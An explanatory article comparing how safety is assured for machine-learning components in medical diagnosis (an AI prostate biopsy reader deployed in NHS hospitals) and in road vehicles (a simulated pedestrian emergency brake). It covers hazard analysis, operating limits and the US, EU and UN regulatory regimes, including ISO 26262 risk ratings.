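# Safety assurance of machine learning in healthcare and in road vehicles: how the two domains differ

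## What safety assurance is and why machine learning makes it harder

Safety assurance means giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Carmakers and medical device makers have done this for decades, and for most of that time engineers wrote the rules that the software in their products followed. Many of these products now contain a machine learning (ML) component, whose behaviour comes from data. Such a component might find pedestrians in a camera image or cancer in a picture of tissue. Both industries have to show that it is safe enough to use, but they use different evidence, partly because the law requires different things of them and partly because mistakes on a road unfold differently from mistakes in a pathology laboratory.

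The two domains share most of their basic vocabulary. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as braking without cause or a missed tumour. Risk combines the probability of a hazard with the severity of its consequences. Analysts can sometimes quantify the probability, but Jia, Verrill and colleagues (2025) point out in *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* that at other times only qualitative estimates from experts are available. A safety requirement states what the system, or one part of it, must do to keep a risk acceptable. For example, an emergency brake might be required to activate if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Evidence is whatever supports the claim that the system meets its requirements, from test results to records of how the product behaves in use. Engineers often set out the claim and its evidence in a safety case,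 a structured argument that an assessor can challenge.

### Two examples: an emergency brake and a biopsy reader

SMIRK is a driver assistance system that brakes for pedestrians on country roads. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code and the complete safety case for its ML component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle, so it is much more useful for seeing how engineers reason about such a system than for judging how one performs on a road. A radar detects an object ahead, and ordinary code calculates the time to collision. If that is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network trained to find pedestrians. Further checks look for images unlike the training data and for physically impossible detections, such as a pedestrian floating in the air. If the network detects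 a pedestrian and the checks find no problem, the car brakes at full force.

The most obvious danger is to a pedestrian whom the system misses. The other hazard is "ghost braking", where the car brakes because the network mistakes another object, such as a traffic cone, for a person. This endangers the people in the car and, on a real road, anyone driving close behind. A collision from either failure would be obvious at once. Borg and colleagues judged that a driver could easily compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking, but would have no chance to counteract ghost braking. The first judgement assumes that the driver is watching the road. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car travels about 78 metres in four seconds, and a driver who has come to rely on the system may spend much of that time realising that it has not braked.

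The medical example is the Paige Prostate Suite, a commercial product in clinical use that analyses digitised slides of prostate needle biopsies. One module labels each slide as benign or suspicious for cancer and marks the spot most likely to be cancerous. Another estimates the Gleason score, the usual measure of how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. Jia and colleagues analysed the product's deployment in National Health Service (NHS) hospitals as part of a project named Articulate Pro. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes the project as one of the first real-time uses of AI in NHS tissue laboratories.

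Here the person exposed to harm is a patient who is not in the room. A missed cancer can delay his treatment, and a false alarm can lead to a needless repeat biopsy. The person who can intervene is the pathologist, who makes the final diagnosis and can ignore the software, order an additional stain or ask a colleague. This process takes hours or days. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*, which gives the project's clinical results, reports that seeing the software's output led pathologists to change their initial diagnosis or grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%), and that 5 of those changes could have affected treatment. It is harder to establish whether every change was a correction. Harm can also go unnoticed for a long time. Low-grade prostate cancers usually grow slowly, so a missed one might be discovered only years later, and a doubtful Gleason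 score might never be discovered because experienced pathologists disagree about the scores too.

### A model's accuracy and a system's safety

In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) distinguish safety from model accuracy. They argue that a claim about safety is meaningful only relative to the system around the model, the model's role in that system, the environment and the hazards present there. An error that is trivial in one setting can be fatal in another.

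A delay in a system's output can matter much less in healthcare than on the road. Jia and colleagues rated delayed output from the Paige software as negligible in severity because the pathologist can go back to reporting without it. A pedestrian detector that gave the right answer five seconds late would be useless.

A model's accuracy on individual images is also an imperfect guide to whether patients will be harmed. Clinicians usually take several samples from each patient, and in one of the hospitals the laboratory cuts three levels from each tissue block, so if the model misses cancer on one slide, the patient may still get the right diagnosis from the others. A correct label can also contribute to a wrong diagnosis. In an earlier study of the Paige software, one pathologist had correctly called a slide cancerous. The software agreed but marked a benign spot, and the pathologist changed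 the diagnosis to benign. A test of whether the model labelled slides correctly would have counted this case as a success. The version in the NHS hospitals presents its findings differently, with a tissue map that shows all the suspicious areas, and Jia and colleagues credit the map with reducing this risk.

### What learning from examples changes

Both examples rest on supervised learning. Developers collect a training set of pairs, each with an input *x* and the label *y* that a correct system should give it, such as a camera frame and the position of the pedestrian, or a slide and the word "cancer". They assume that some unknown function *f* connects inputs to labels, and they look for a function *h* that approximates it. They choose a loss, which measures how far the outputs of *h* are from the labels, and adjust the model's internal parameters, often millions of them, to make the loss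 small. Nobody writes *h* by hand because a single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers. Developers want the model to generalise, meaning to give good results on inputs that were not in the training set, but low loss on the training set does not guarantee this.

Machine learning makes assurance harder because training examples take the place of a written specification. A reviewer can check ordinary code against a written description of what it should do, but no such description exists for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, describe this as a shift from explicit assumptions to implicit ones in the training data and model architecture. A gap in the data is then a gap in the specification that nobody decided on. For example, SMIRK's training and test images came from a simulator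 with a limited catalogue of human figures, in which every child was a boy and every road worker was a man.

In medicine, the labels used to train a model can be unreliable. Paige trained its detection module on existing pathology reports, which gave each slide a single label, benign or cancerous. The only available ground truth for the Gleason score is human opinion, so a model trained on it inherits its subjectivity, even if the model scores more consistently than people do. Jia and colleagues therefore write of "discrepant" scores rather than wrong ones.

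Collecting more examples helps only up to a point. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, a study of the functional safety standard for road vehicles, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) observed that a training set is always a subset of what the system could encounter. They added that even a representative set may contain too few dangerous cases, because these are often rare.

With machine learning, correctness is also measured as a rate. The requirements on SMIRK's pedestrian detector include an accuracy of 93% within 80 metres and a limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. These figures are less alarming than they sound because the camera delivers ten images a second, which gives the detector many chances to detect each pedestrian. Borg and colleagues therefore added a requirement that in 99% of sequences of five images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. A detector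 that missed pedestrians in 7% of images purely at random would fail this requirement, because it would miss two or more out of five about 4% of the time. Real misses are unlikely to be random, since whatever hides a pedestrian in one image, such as poor contrast or an odd posture, is probably still there a tenth of a second later. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how errors cluster, which can determine whether the car brakes in time.

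Missed detections and false alarms must also both be kept low. A more sensitive detector will generally miss fewer pedestrians but make the car brake more often when nobody is there, and a more sensitive cancer model will miss fewer tumours but send more healthy tissue for further tests. Paterson and colleagues note that a single number rarely captures safe performance for this reason, and that someone has to decide on the balance. That decision depends on how much harm each kind of error does and who is there to catch it. The model does not contain this information about the road or the clinic.

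Finally, the data a model receives in use can differ from the data used to develop it, which is called distribution shift. For example, a detector trained on clear days may be used in fog, or a tissue model may be given out-of-focus slides, which Jia and colleagues list as a possible cause of missed cancers. Each released version of the Paige algorithm stays fixed and is not tuned for individual hospitals, so the shift comes entirely from its surroundings. These vary even between hospitals using the same product, and the three NHS sites needed three different technical set-ups to connect it. Ullrich and colleagues, surveying the research on driving, conclude that it remains unclear how such shifts affect safety specifically. Developers can often measure a drop in accuracy, but they need a further argument to establish how much more dangerous the vehicle has become.

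### Where the system is meant to work

No model works everywhere, so both domains require a statement of the conditions in which a model is supposed to work. For driving, the operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, including roads, weather, speeds and times of day, in which a driving system is designed to work. SMIRK has a narrow ODD, limited to single-lane asphalt roads in open countryside, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. It allows no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at constant speed.

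Real products need far wider domains, which are hard to write down. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) assumes that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, so testers need a way to cover the essential ones. In *Setting AI in context*, Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022) studied an automotive supplier that develops ML-based perception and found that defining the operating context was itself a challenge, in an industry where many companies share the development work.

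The medical counterpart is intended use, meaning the medical purpose, patients, users and setting for which a maker markets a device. It is less about the physical conditions in which the device works and more about what people do with it. For example, the US approval of the Paige software's detection module covers use as a second read, where the pathologist reaches a diagnosis before consulting the software. In Britain and the European Union, the module may also run as a concurrent read, with its output available from the start. Both uses involve the same tissue and diagnostic task, but they differ in when the pathologist can see the software's output.

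The two kinds of limit are also enforced differently. Much of an ODD concerns quantities that a vehicle can measure, such as its speed and position, so engineers can build it to detect when it is leaving its domain. Paterson and colleagues call for monitors that match the description of the operating environment, backed by a recovery mechanism such as a switch to another mode of operation. In an automated driving system, which performs the whole driving task, that mode can be a controlled stop. A driver assistance system like SMIRK instead compares the camera image with its training data and leaves braking to the driver if the image is too unfamiliar.

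Rejecting unfamiliar images should reduce ghost braking, but it could also suppress the braking needed to save a pedestrian who looks unlike anything in the training data. The evidence for SMIRK's version of this check is also thin, because the unfamiliar objects in its data were plain geometric shapes such as spheres and cones. Borg and colleagues concede that generating data in a simulator particularly limits the value of such negative examples.

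Software can also enforce some limits on how a medical device is used. In the hospital that Jia and colleagues describe, the laboratory's information system uses specimen and stain codes to select which slides go to the Paige software. But it cannot tell from a stain code whether the pathologist has formed an opinion before opening the results, as a second read requires. For limits of this kind, the maker relies on instructions for use, training that includes examples of typical failures, and the pathologist's judgement. This is reasonable when a trained person has days to think, but it would not work in a car when only four seconds are available.

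It also spreads responsibility well beyond the maker. In its project on ML in healthcare, the University of York argues for a whole-system approach that includes regulators, hospital trusts and patients as well as manufacturers. In the NHS deployment, for example, one hospital required that patients' identities be removed from slides before they reached the software. This protected privacy but created a new way for results to be attached to the wrong patient, so the team added a unique link from each patient's record to the matching results. The maker could hardly have foreseen this problem when it applied for approval.

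*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes to extend the ODD from driving to AI systems in general, with a separate risk assessment for each intended use. In medicine, this might well sharpen the description of which scanners, stains and patients a model can handle. It would help less in describing limits that depend on the clinician's attention. Jia and colleagues rated the misplaced marker on a cancerous slide as a negligible hazard because, in their experience so far, pathologists still found the cancer. They add that the rating would have to change if, over time, the marker led pathologists to search the rest of the tissue less carefully.

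## What the law in each domain requires a maker to show

In the United States, a federal agency reviews most diagnostic software before doctors can use it, but a carmaker can sell a vehicle after declaring for itself that it meets the safety standards. In the European Union, a public authority must approve each type of vehicle before sale, while a private company chosen and paid by the maker often checks medical devices. Who decides therefore depends as much on the country as on the product. The consistent difference between the domains is the legal test, since vehicle law in both places is concerned with unreasonable risk and device law with whether the benefit to patients outweighs the risk.

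### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems (ADSs) under different treaties. Their technical requirements are essentially the same. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose parties accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China and does not provide for mutual recognition. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, and the vote was unanimous, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald.

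Neither vote immediately bound any maker. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* expected entry into force in about a month, but the formal notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them object. The GTR has no date for taking effect. *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, explains that the vote establishes a GTR and that each country then decides through its own process how much of it to adopt. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China has said it will write mandatory national standards on top of the GTR, with more detailed technical requirements.

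Both sets of rules apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task, including those that let the driver look away but may ask them to take over. They don't cover driver assistance. If anyone sold a car with an emergency brake like SMIRK, the brake would instead have to meet UN Regulation No. 152, which sets pass-or-fail track tests in which the car drives at dummies of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

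The new rules depend much less on tests of that kind. A co-chair of the drafting group explains, in the session reports collected with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), that they rely more on the maker's safety management system, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods. This is sensible for a system that has to drive in ordinary traffic, because a fixed list of track tests would cover very little of what it meets there, and a maker could tune its software to the list. However, an authority then has to judge an argument, which is harder than reading off a stopping distance.

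A safety management system is the processes a company uses to keep its product safe from development to the end of its use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January 2026 draft, says this system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external. These audits examine the company rather than the car. Auditors might check who has the power to stop a release, or how a report of a near miss reaches the engineers. Good results make it more likely that the company will find its mistakes, but a well-run company can still build a detector that fails to see a person in the road.

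The evidence about the car itself goes into the safety case, where the maker must argue that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk within its ODD. The maker must also describe the ODD. The draft's requirements on driving are qualitative. For example, the system must not cause collisions by the way it drives, and it must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. Sidley notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and mandates no particular technology.

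The maker can draw its evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, but it must show that each test environment is credible, which matters most for simulation. SMIRK's whole safety case comes from a simulator, so under a rule like this its developers would have to show that a detector's results on rendered pedestrians are evidence of how it performs on real ones. The authority can question the simulator and ask for demonstrations or further tests. After release, the maker must monitor the system's performance, report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities and use the findings to revise its hazard analysis. The vehicle must also carry a recorder for safety-related data.

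Under Regulation No. 185, a national type-approval authority reviews the safety case. Under mutual recognition, a vehicle that one country approves can be sold in the others without further checks. Switzerland asked whether the draft's competence requirements for authorities would also apply in countries that only receive approved vehicles, and the United Kingdom's representative answered that they would apply only to the authority that grants the approval. The choice of authority matters more here than it would with a pass-or-fail test, because two competent authorities could reasonably disagree about the same safety case and a maker can choose where to apply.

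UNECE's *GTR26 and UN R185 Guidance and Interpretation Document* (2026) is meant to reduce this problem. It covers the evidence makers should provide and is intended to get manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies to apply the rules in the same way. It went to the forum's November 2026 session for consideration only. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the possible date for adopting the guidance, so the Regulation could be in force for about two months before the guidance is final.

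The rules may also need more work on machine learning. In some newer designs, a single "end-to-end" model does everything from perception to driving decisions. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN drafting group consider whether such systems need requirements of their own. According to UNECE's summary, Japan is concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. A safety case for SMIRK can treat the pedestrian detector separately from the code that applies the brakes. An end-to-end model can't be divided this way, so its safety case would have to rely more on how the whole car behaves.

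### The competent and careful driver

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, describes the standard in the two drafts as a system at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This is more demanding than matching the average driver, because ordinary crash statistics include people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so the maker has to construct the comparison.

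UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the guidance, describes the driver as a general concept and leaves the method to the maker. The maker should explain how it has applied the concept and accounted for national differences. Some methods start from a reference driver. For instance, a maker might simulate a driver with a fixed reaction time and braking force, and check that the ADS avoids every collision this driver would avoid. Other methods start from behaviour, such as always keeping a distance in which the car can stop. Makers may combine approaches, and the document does not presume that any one approach is better. Makers that use data on a population of drivers have to select and interpret the data properly.

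These methods can produce different results for the same car. Suppose an ADS reacts faster than any human to a pedestrian stepping out, but also brakes hard for shadows. It could outperform the reference driver in every pedestrian scenario and still be hit from behind more often than a human-driven car. Whether it "caused" those collisions is arguable, because the driver behind is usually at fault. They would appear in a count of all crashes but not in a set of pedestrian scenarios.

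The law can reasonably leave the method open, because no measure of driving safety is mature enough to write into law and a bad one would be difficult to remove. But an authority may then receive two safety cases that define the careful driver differently, with no agreed way to decide which car is safer. Makers also have some room to choose a comparison that makes their system look safer. How well this approach works will depend largely on how willing authorities are to reject weak comparisons, which none has yet had to do under these rules.

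### Vehicles in the European Union and the United States

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a fixed route, and cars that park themselves in predefined facilities. The national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the system. The system must pass tests, and the maker must supply documentation showing that it is free of unreasonable risk, including a formal statement to that effect.

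The 2022 text defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to the occupants and other road users that is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. Because the comparison is of overall risk, a system could have some crashes that no human driver would have, as long as it avoided enough others. The definition does not mention a careful driver, so taken alone it is easier to satisfy than the UN standard.

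The regulation also distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hazards from malfunctions such as a failed sensor, from operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise without any fault, such as a missed detection in fog or low sun. Most of the difficulty with an ML component concerns operational safety. For example, SMIRK's network could mistake a traffic cone for a person while every part of it is running as its developers built it.

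Unlike the UN rules, the technical annex of 2022 gave an indicative numerical acceptance criterion of 10<sup>-7</sup> fatalities per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, lorries and cars. That is one death in ten million hours, which a fleet of 1,000 vehicles working ten hours a day would take nearly three years to drive. A maker could use other measures if it could justify them. The Commission has since revised the regulation through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), in force since 24 March 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026) explains that the revision removes the cap on the number of self-parking vehicles that authorities can approve. According to the draft text published by Europalov, a Norwegian site on European law, the revision also brings several definitions closer to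 the UN framework. The definition of unreasonable risk and the figure given here date from 2022, so a maker would need to check both against the current text.

Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation No. 185 into its approval system soon after the UN vote. The United States is much less likely to follow. Makers there certify that their vehicles comply with the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and need no federal approval before sale. NHTSA can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and order recalls. US law also uses the idea of unreasonable risk, as the statute behind these standards defines motor vehicle safety as protecting the public from unreasonable risk of accidents and of death or injury in them. There is no federal safety standard for ADSs yet, so a maker can comply with every standard in force without giving NHTSA any argument that its software drives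 well. Some states add conditions, such as the permits California requires for testing and deploying driverless cars.

Self-certification works best when a standard is a test that anyone can repeat, and federal law requires the standards to be specific and objective. A safety case is an argument, so it does not fit that description. It would be odd for a company to certify that its own argument was convincing, and a court would have trouble deciding whether the certificate was false. This may be one reason Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not turn the UN text into regulations. The firm still expects the text to influence what American regulators regard as credible evidence.

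On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving systems (ADSs). The new version may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases, and the public has until July 2027 to comment. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would clarify and expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. Until one of these efforts produces a binding rule, most federal oversight of an ADS will come after it is on the road.

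### Medical devices in the United States

The federal government takes nearly the opposite approach to medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most diagnostic software before it reaches the market, and the legal test is "reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness". Under FDA regulations, there is reasonable assurance of safety when valid scientific evidence shows that a device's probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, for its intended use and with adequate instructions and warnings. There is reasonable assurance of effectiveness when using the device will give clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

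The definition of safety therefore includes benefit. A device that often harms patients can be "safe" in this sense if they would do much worse without it. A device that achieves nothing does not meet the definition, even if it is harmless.

Some medical software does not have to meet this test. Since 2016, the law has excluded some programs that help clinicians make decisions. One condition is that the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Software that analyses medical images or tissue slides does not qualify. That seems right, since a pathologist who can examine a suspicious spot on a slide still cannot follow how a network with millions of parameters came to mark it.

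A maker can bring a device to market by one of three main routes, depending on the device's risk and whether a similar device already exists. Most products with an ML component use the 510(k) route. The maker must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and the maker must show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

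Under the UN rules an ADS must be as safe as a careful human driver, whereas a 510(k) device must be as safe and effective as another product, called the predicate. If the predicate was mediocre, a mediocre successor can pass. Each cleared device can also serve as a predicate for the next, so small differences can accumulate between a new device and the one FDA originally examined. One argument for the route is that it saves makers from repeating trials to prove what is already known about a familiar kind of device. That argument is weaker for ML, because two products with the same purpose may have been trained on data from different patients and may fail on different images. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, a list from its device centre, includes guidance on choosing a predicate and on using clinical data in a 510(k) submission, both marked as under construction.

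The De Novo route is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate. The maker has to show that general rules, alone or with "special controls" for that kind of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Special controls can include performance tests and warnings on the label. The Paige software's cancer detection module entered the American market this way in 2021. Later products of the same type can use it as a predicate if they meet its special controls, so a single De Novo decision can set the standard of evidence for a whole class of software.

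The highest-risk devices need premarket approval. The maker's own evidence, usually from clinical trials, must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. Very few ML products have gone through this process. Most diagnostic software leaves the final decision to a clinician, which helps keep it in the middle risk class.

None of the three routes was designed for software that learns from data. In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on what makers of AI-enabled devices should submit. Its recommendations include describing where the training and test data came from, reporting performance for different groups of patients and explaining how the maker will monitor the device in use. The final version is on FDA's B-list for fiscal year 2026, a list of documents the agency intends to publish if resources permit. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, so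 a final version may have replaced the draft. Guidance is not binding, whether draft or final, but few makers would ignore the recommendations of the agency that reviews their devices.

### Medical devices in the European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, the maker of a low-risk device can declare for itself that the device complies. The maker of a riskier device needs a certificate from a notified body, an organisation designated by a national authority, because the EU has no counterpart to FDA that decides on individual devices. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment nearly always needs a certificate. Its risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could do, and is highest where the result could be death or irreversible damage to a patient's health.

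Private notified bodies compete for the business of the makers they examine, which gives them an incentive to please those makers. National authorities limit this by supervising notified bodies, and can withdraw their designation. The problem is milder in vehicle approval because, although technical services can also be private companies, a public authority makes the final decision.

The substantive test resembles the American one. Devices must be safe and perform as intended, and any risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to the patient. The maker shows this through a clinical evaluation, which is a planned and continuing assessment of the clinical data on its device. The data can come from a trial of the device, from published studies, or from another device that the maker shows to be equivalent. The regulation defines clinical benefit as a positive impact on a person's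 health, measured by outcomes that matter to patients, and expressly counts outcomes related to diagnosis, so a maker of diagnostic software does not necessarily have to show that patients live longer.

The Paige software is an example, although software that analyses tissue samples comes under a related law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. That law divides the evidence into three parts. The maker must first show scientific validity, meaning that what the test detects is associated with the disease. This is easy for prostate cancer, which pathologists have diagnosed from the appearance of tissue for generations. The maker must then show analytical performance, which for software like this means detecting the relevant features in a slide accurately and repeatably. The third part, clinical performance, is harder to show because the results must match patients' actual condition when the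 software is used by the users, and on the population, that the maker has specified. Excellent results on slides from one hospital are good evidence of analytical performance but only a start on showing clinical performance.

### The AI Act and the objection to double regulation

The EU's AI Act also treats the two domains differently. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under the laws listed in the Act's first annex, and those laws require a third party to assess the product. Medical devices and in vitro diagnostics are in Section A of the annex, to which the Act's requirements apply directly. Motor vehicles are in Section B, to which most of the Act does not apply. Instead, the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components.

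This division follows how EU product law already worked. Device law sets general requirements, and makers must show, usually with a notified body, that they have met them. The AI Act uses the same method, so its requirements can be added to an existing assessment. Vehicle law consists of detailed technical rules, many agreed at the UN, which public authorities apply. If the AI Act had added a second approval procedure, a car with a valid type approval could still have been barred from sale.

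The Act adds considerable requirements for medical software. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The system must keep logs, and its design must let people oversee it effectively, including by helping them stay aware of their tendency to rely too heavily on its output. The pathologist who changed a correct diagnosis after seeing the Paige software's misplaced marker is an example of that tendency.

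An amendment published in July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for high-risk AI in Section A products. If a maker has lawfully placed at least one unit of a type and model on the market by then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new obligations unless it significantly changes the design, in which case the full requirements apply. Makers therefore have a reason to release products before the date and some reason to avoid improving them afterwards. The second incentive is awkward for software whose performance can drift as hospitals change their scanners.

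The European Parliament wanted to move all the product laws in Section A to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery. The Commission must now write the Act's substantive requirements into machinery law by August 2028. Vehicles remain in Section B, although the amendment lets member states set up national schemes for real-world testing of high-risk AI in Section B products.

The medical device industry had campaigned for the treatment that machinery received. MedTech Europe's *Reaction to the provisional agreement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) argues that AI requirements belong inside the device regulations, to avoid overlapping obligations. Device law already requires risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale, and the AI Act requires its own versions of all three. The industry association welcomed the delay it had asked for and noted that the agreement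 may allow some of the Act's requirements to be limited where device law gives equivalent protection. It intends to raise the matter again during the current revision of the device regulations.

One argument for keeping both laws is that the 2017 device regulation has requirements for software in general but none specifically for training data, and gaps in that data are one of the main reasons ML components go wrong. The Act also protects interests besides health, such as freedom from discrimination. Makers can avoid some of the duplication, because the Act lets them combine the two sets of documentation and have one notified body assess both. Moving the requirements into device law would also leave them without effect until someone wrote them into it.

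The industry's complaint about paperwork is fair, because two laws that describe risk management in slightly different words create legal work without making patients safer. Its position on training data is less convincing, at least until the device regulations contain equally specific requirements. If the revision added them, the main remaining argument for a separate layer of law would be that it protects other rights.

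### Unreasonable risk and benefit to the patient

A vehicle maker has to show that an automated car does not pose an unreasonable risk to anyone on the road. It does not have to show that the car is useful, so the approval authority would have no reason to object to a robotaxi that was slow, expensive and took indirect routes. A device maker has to show both that the risks are acceptable and that patients benefit.

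The difference makes sense given who bears the risk. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi gets nothing from the ride and never agreed to share the street with it, so it would be unfair for the law to let a maker offset her risk against the passenger's convenience. In medicine, the person exposed to a treatment's side effects is usually the one it might cure, so it is reasonable to weigh the risk against the benefit. This is less true of diagnostic software. A more sensitive cancer detector helps the men whose tumours it finds, but the needless repeat biopsies are done on men who have no cancer. Regulators weigh the benefits and harms across the whole group of patients, although any one man may experience only the harm.

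Vehicle law allows for one kind of benefit, which is fewer crashes. An ADS that prevents many of the collisions human drivers cause can cause some new ones and still satisfy the EU's 2022 definition. This only weighs one risk against another, so a maker could not use improvements in comfort or mobility to justify a car that was more dangerous than a human driver.

The two tests lead to different evidence. A carmaker can build much of its argument from the car's behaviour, including how often it crashes and how it reacts in scenarios that would challenge a careful driver. A device maker has to connect its software's output to an effect on patients. A correct label on a slide helps a patient only if the pathologist notices it, interprets it properly and acts on it, and the change in treatment works. Device law therefore calls for clinical evidence, and what that evidence must cover depends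 heavily on the maker's description of patients, users and setting.

In practice, makers often need weaker proof of benefit than the legal definitions suggest. European law counts a better diagnosis as a benefit in itself, and the 510(k) route lets a maker rely on what FDA accepted for an earlier product. Diagnostic software can therefore reach the market based on its accuracy on stored images, without a trial testing whether patients do better when their doctors use it.

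## Hazard analysis: from a possible harm to a requirement on the model

A hazard analysis starts from a harm that a product could cause and works back to requirements on the product's parts. Engineers in both domains list what could go wrong, judge how serious and how likely each harm is, and write requirements to reduce the risks they cannot accept. For an ML component, the analysis should produce a requirement that testers can measure, such as SMIRK's limit of 7% on missed pedestrians within 50 metres. Carmakers' and device makers' procedures differ most in how they account for a driver or clinician who might catch the component's mistake.

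### Rating a hazard on the road

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers harm from faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers pair an undesired behaviour of the vehicle with a driving situation and rate the pair on three scales.

| Scale | What engineers rate | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S0 (no injuries), S1 (light or moderate), S2 (severe, survival probable), S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain) |
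| Exposure | How likely the driving situation is | E1 (very low) to E4 (high) |
| Controllability | Whether the driver or others nearby can prevent the harm | C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply), C2 (normally), C3 (with difficulty or not at all) |

A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. If none of the ratings is zero, their sum determines the level. A total of 7 gives ASIL A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means that the maker's ordinary quality processes are enough.

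If a car with SMIRK's design drove on a real road at 70 km/h and braked at full force for a traffic cone, a car following closely could run into it. An analyst might expect severe injuries that people would probably survive (S2) and judge that another car is close behind a moderate share of the time (E3). Borg and colleagues thought a driver would have no chance to counteract ghost braking, which suggests C3. These ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. An analyst who considered close followers more common would choose E4 and get ASIL C, and one who also expected deaths would get ASIL D. These ratings are illustrative, but real ones vary too. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives some types of unintended braking as examples of ASIL C and some types of unwanted deceleration as examples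 of ASIL D.

Under the same method, a missed pedestrian scores S3 because the harm could be fatal, E2 because pedestrians are rare on country roads, and C1 because Borg and colleagues thought the driver could easily compensate by braking. The total is 6, which means QM, so the failure most likely to kill someone gets a lower rating than the one that causes a rear-end collision. If the driver has stopped watching the road, C3 is more realistic and the rating rises to ASIL B.

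Engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car shall not brake hard without cause", and give it the ASIL of the hazard. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) describes how engineers refine this goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements, all of which inherit the ASIL. For software, the ASIL determines how rigorously engineers must work, not what failure rate is permitted. The standard lists 83 software methods and recommends some more strongly than others depending on the ASIL.

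Many of these methods depend on a written specification or on code that a person can read. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how many would still apply if one of the two were missing, giving more weight to methods that the standard highly recommends. Without a specification, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still applied. With a specification but an unreadable model, nearly all the testing methods still applied, but only about a quarter of the verification methods did, a group that includes inspections and walkthroughs. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a full specification nor readable logic, so engineers can only partly achieve the rigour that ASIL B requires.

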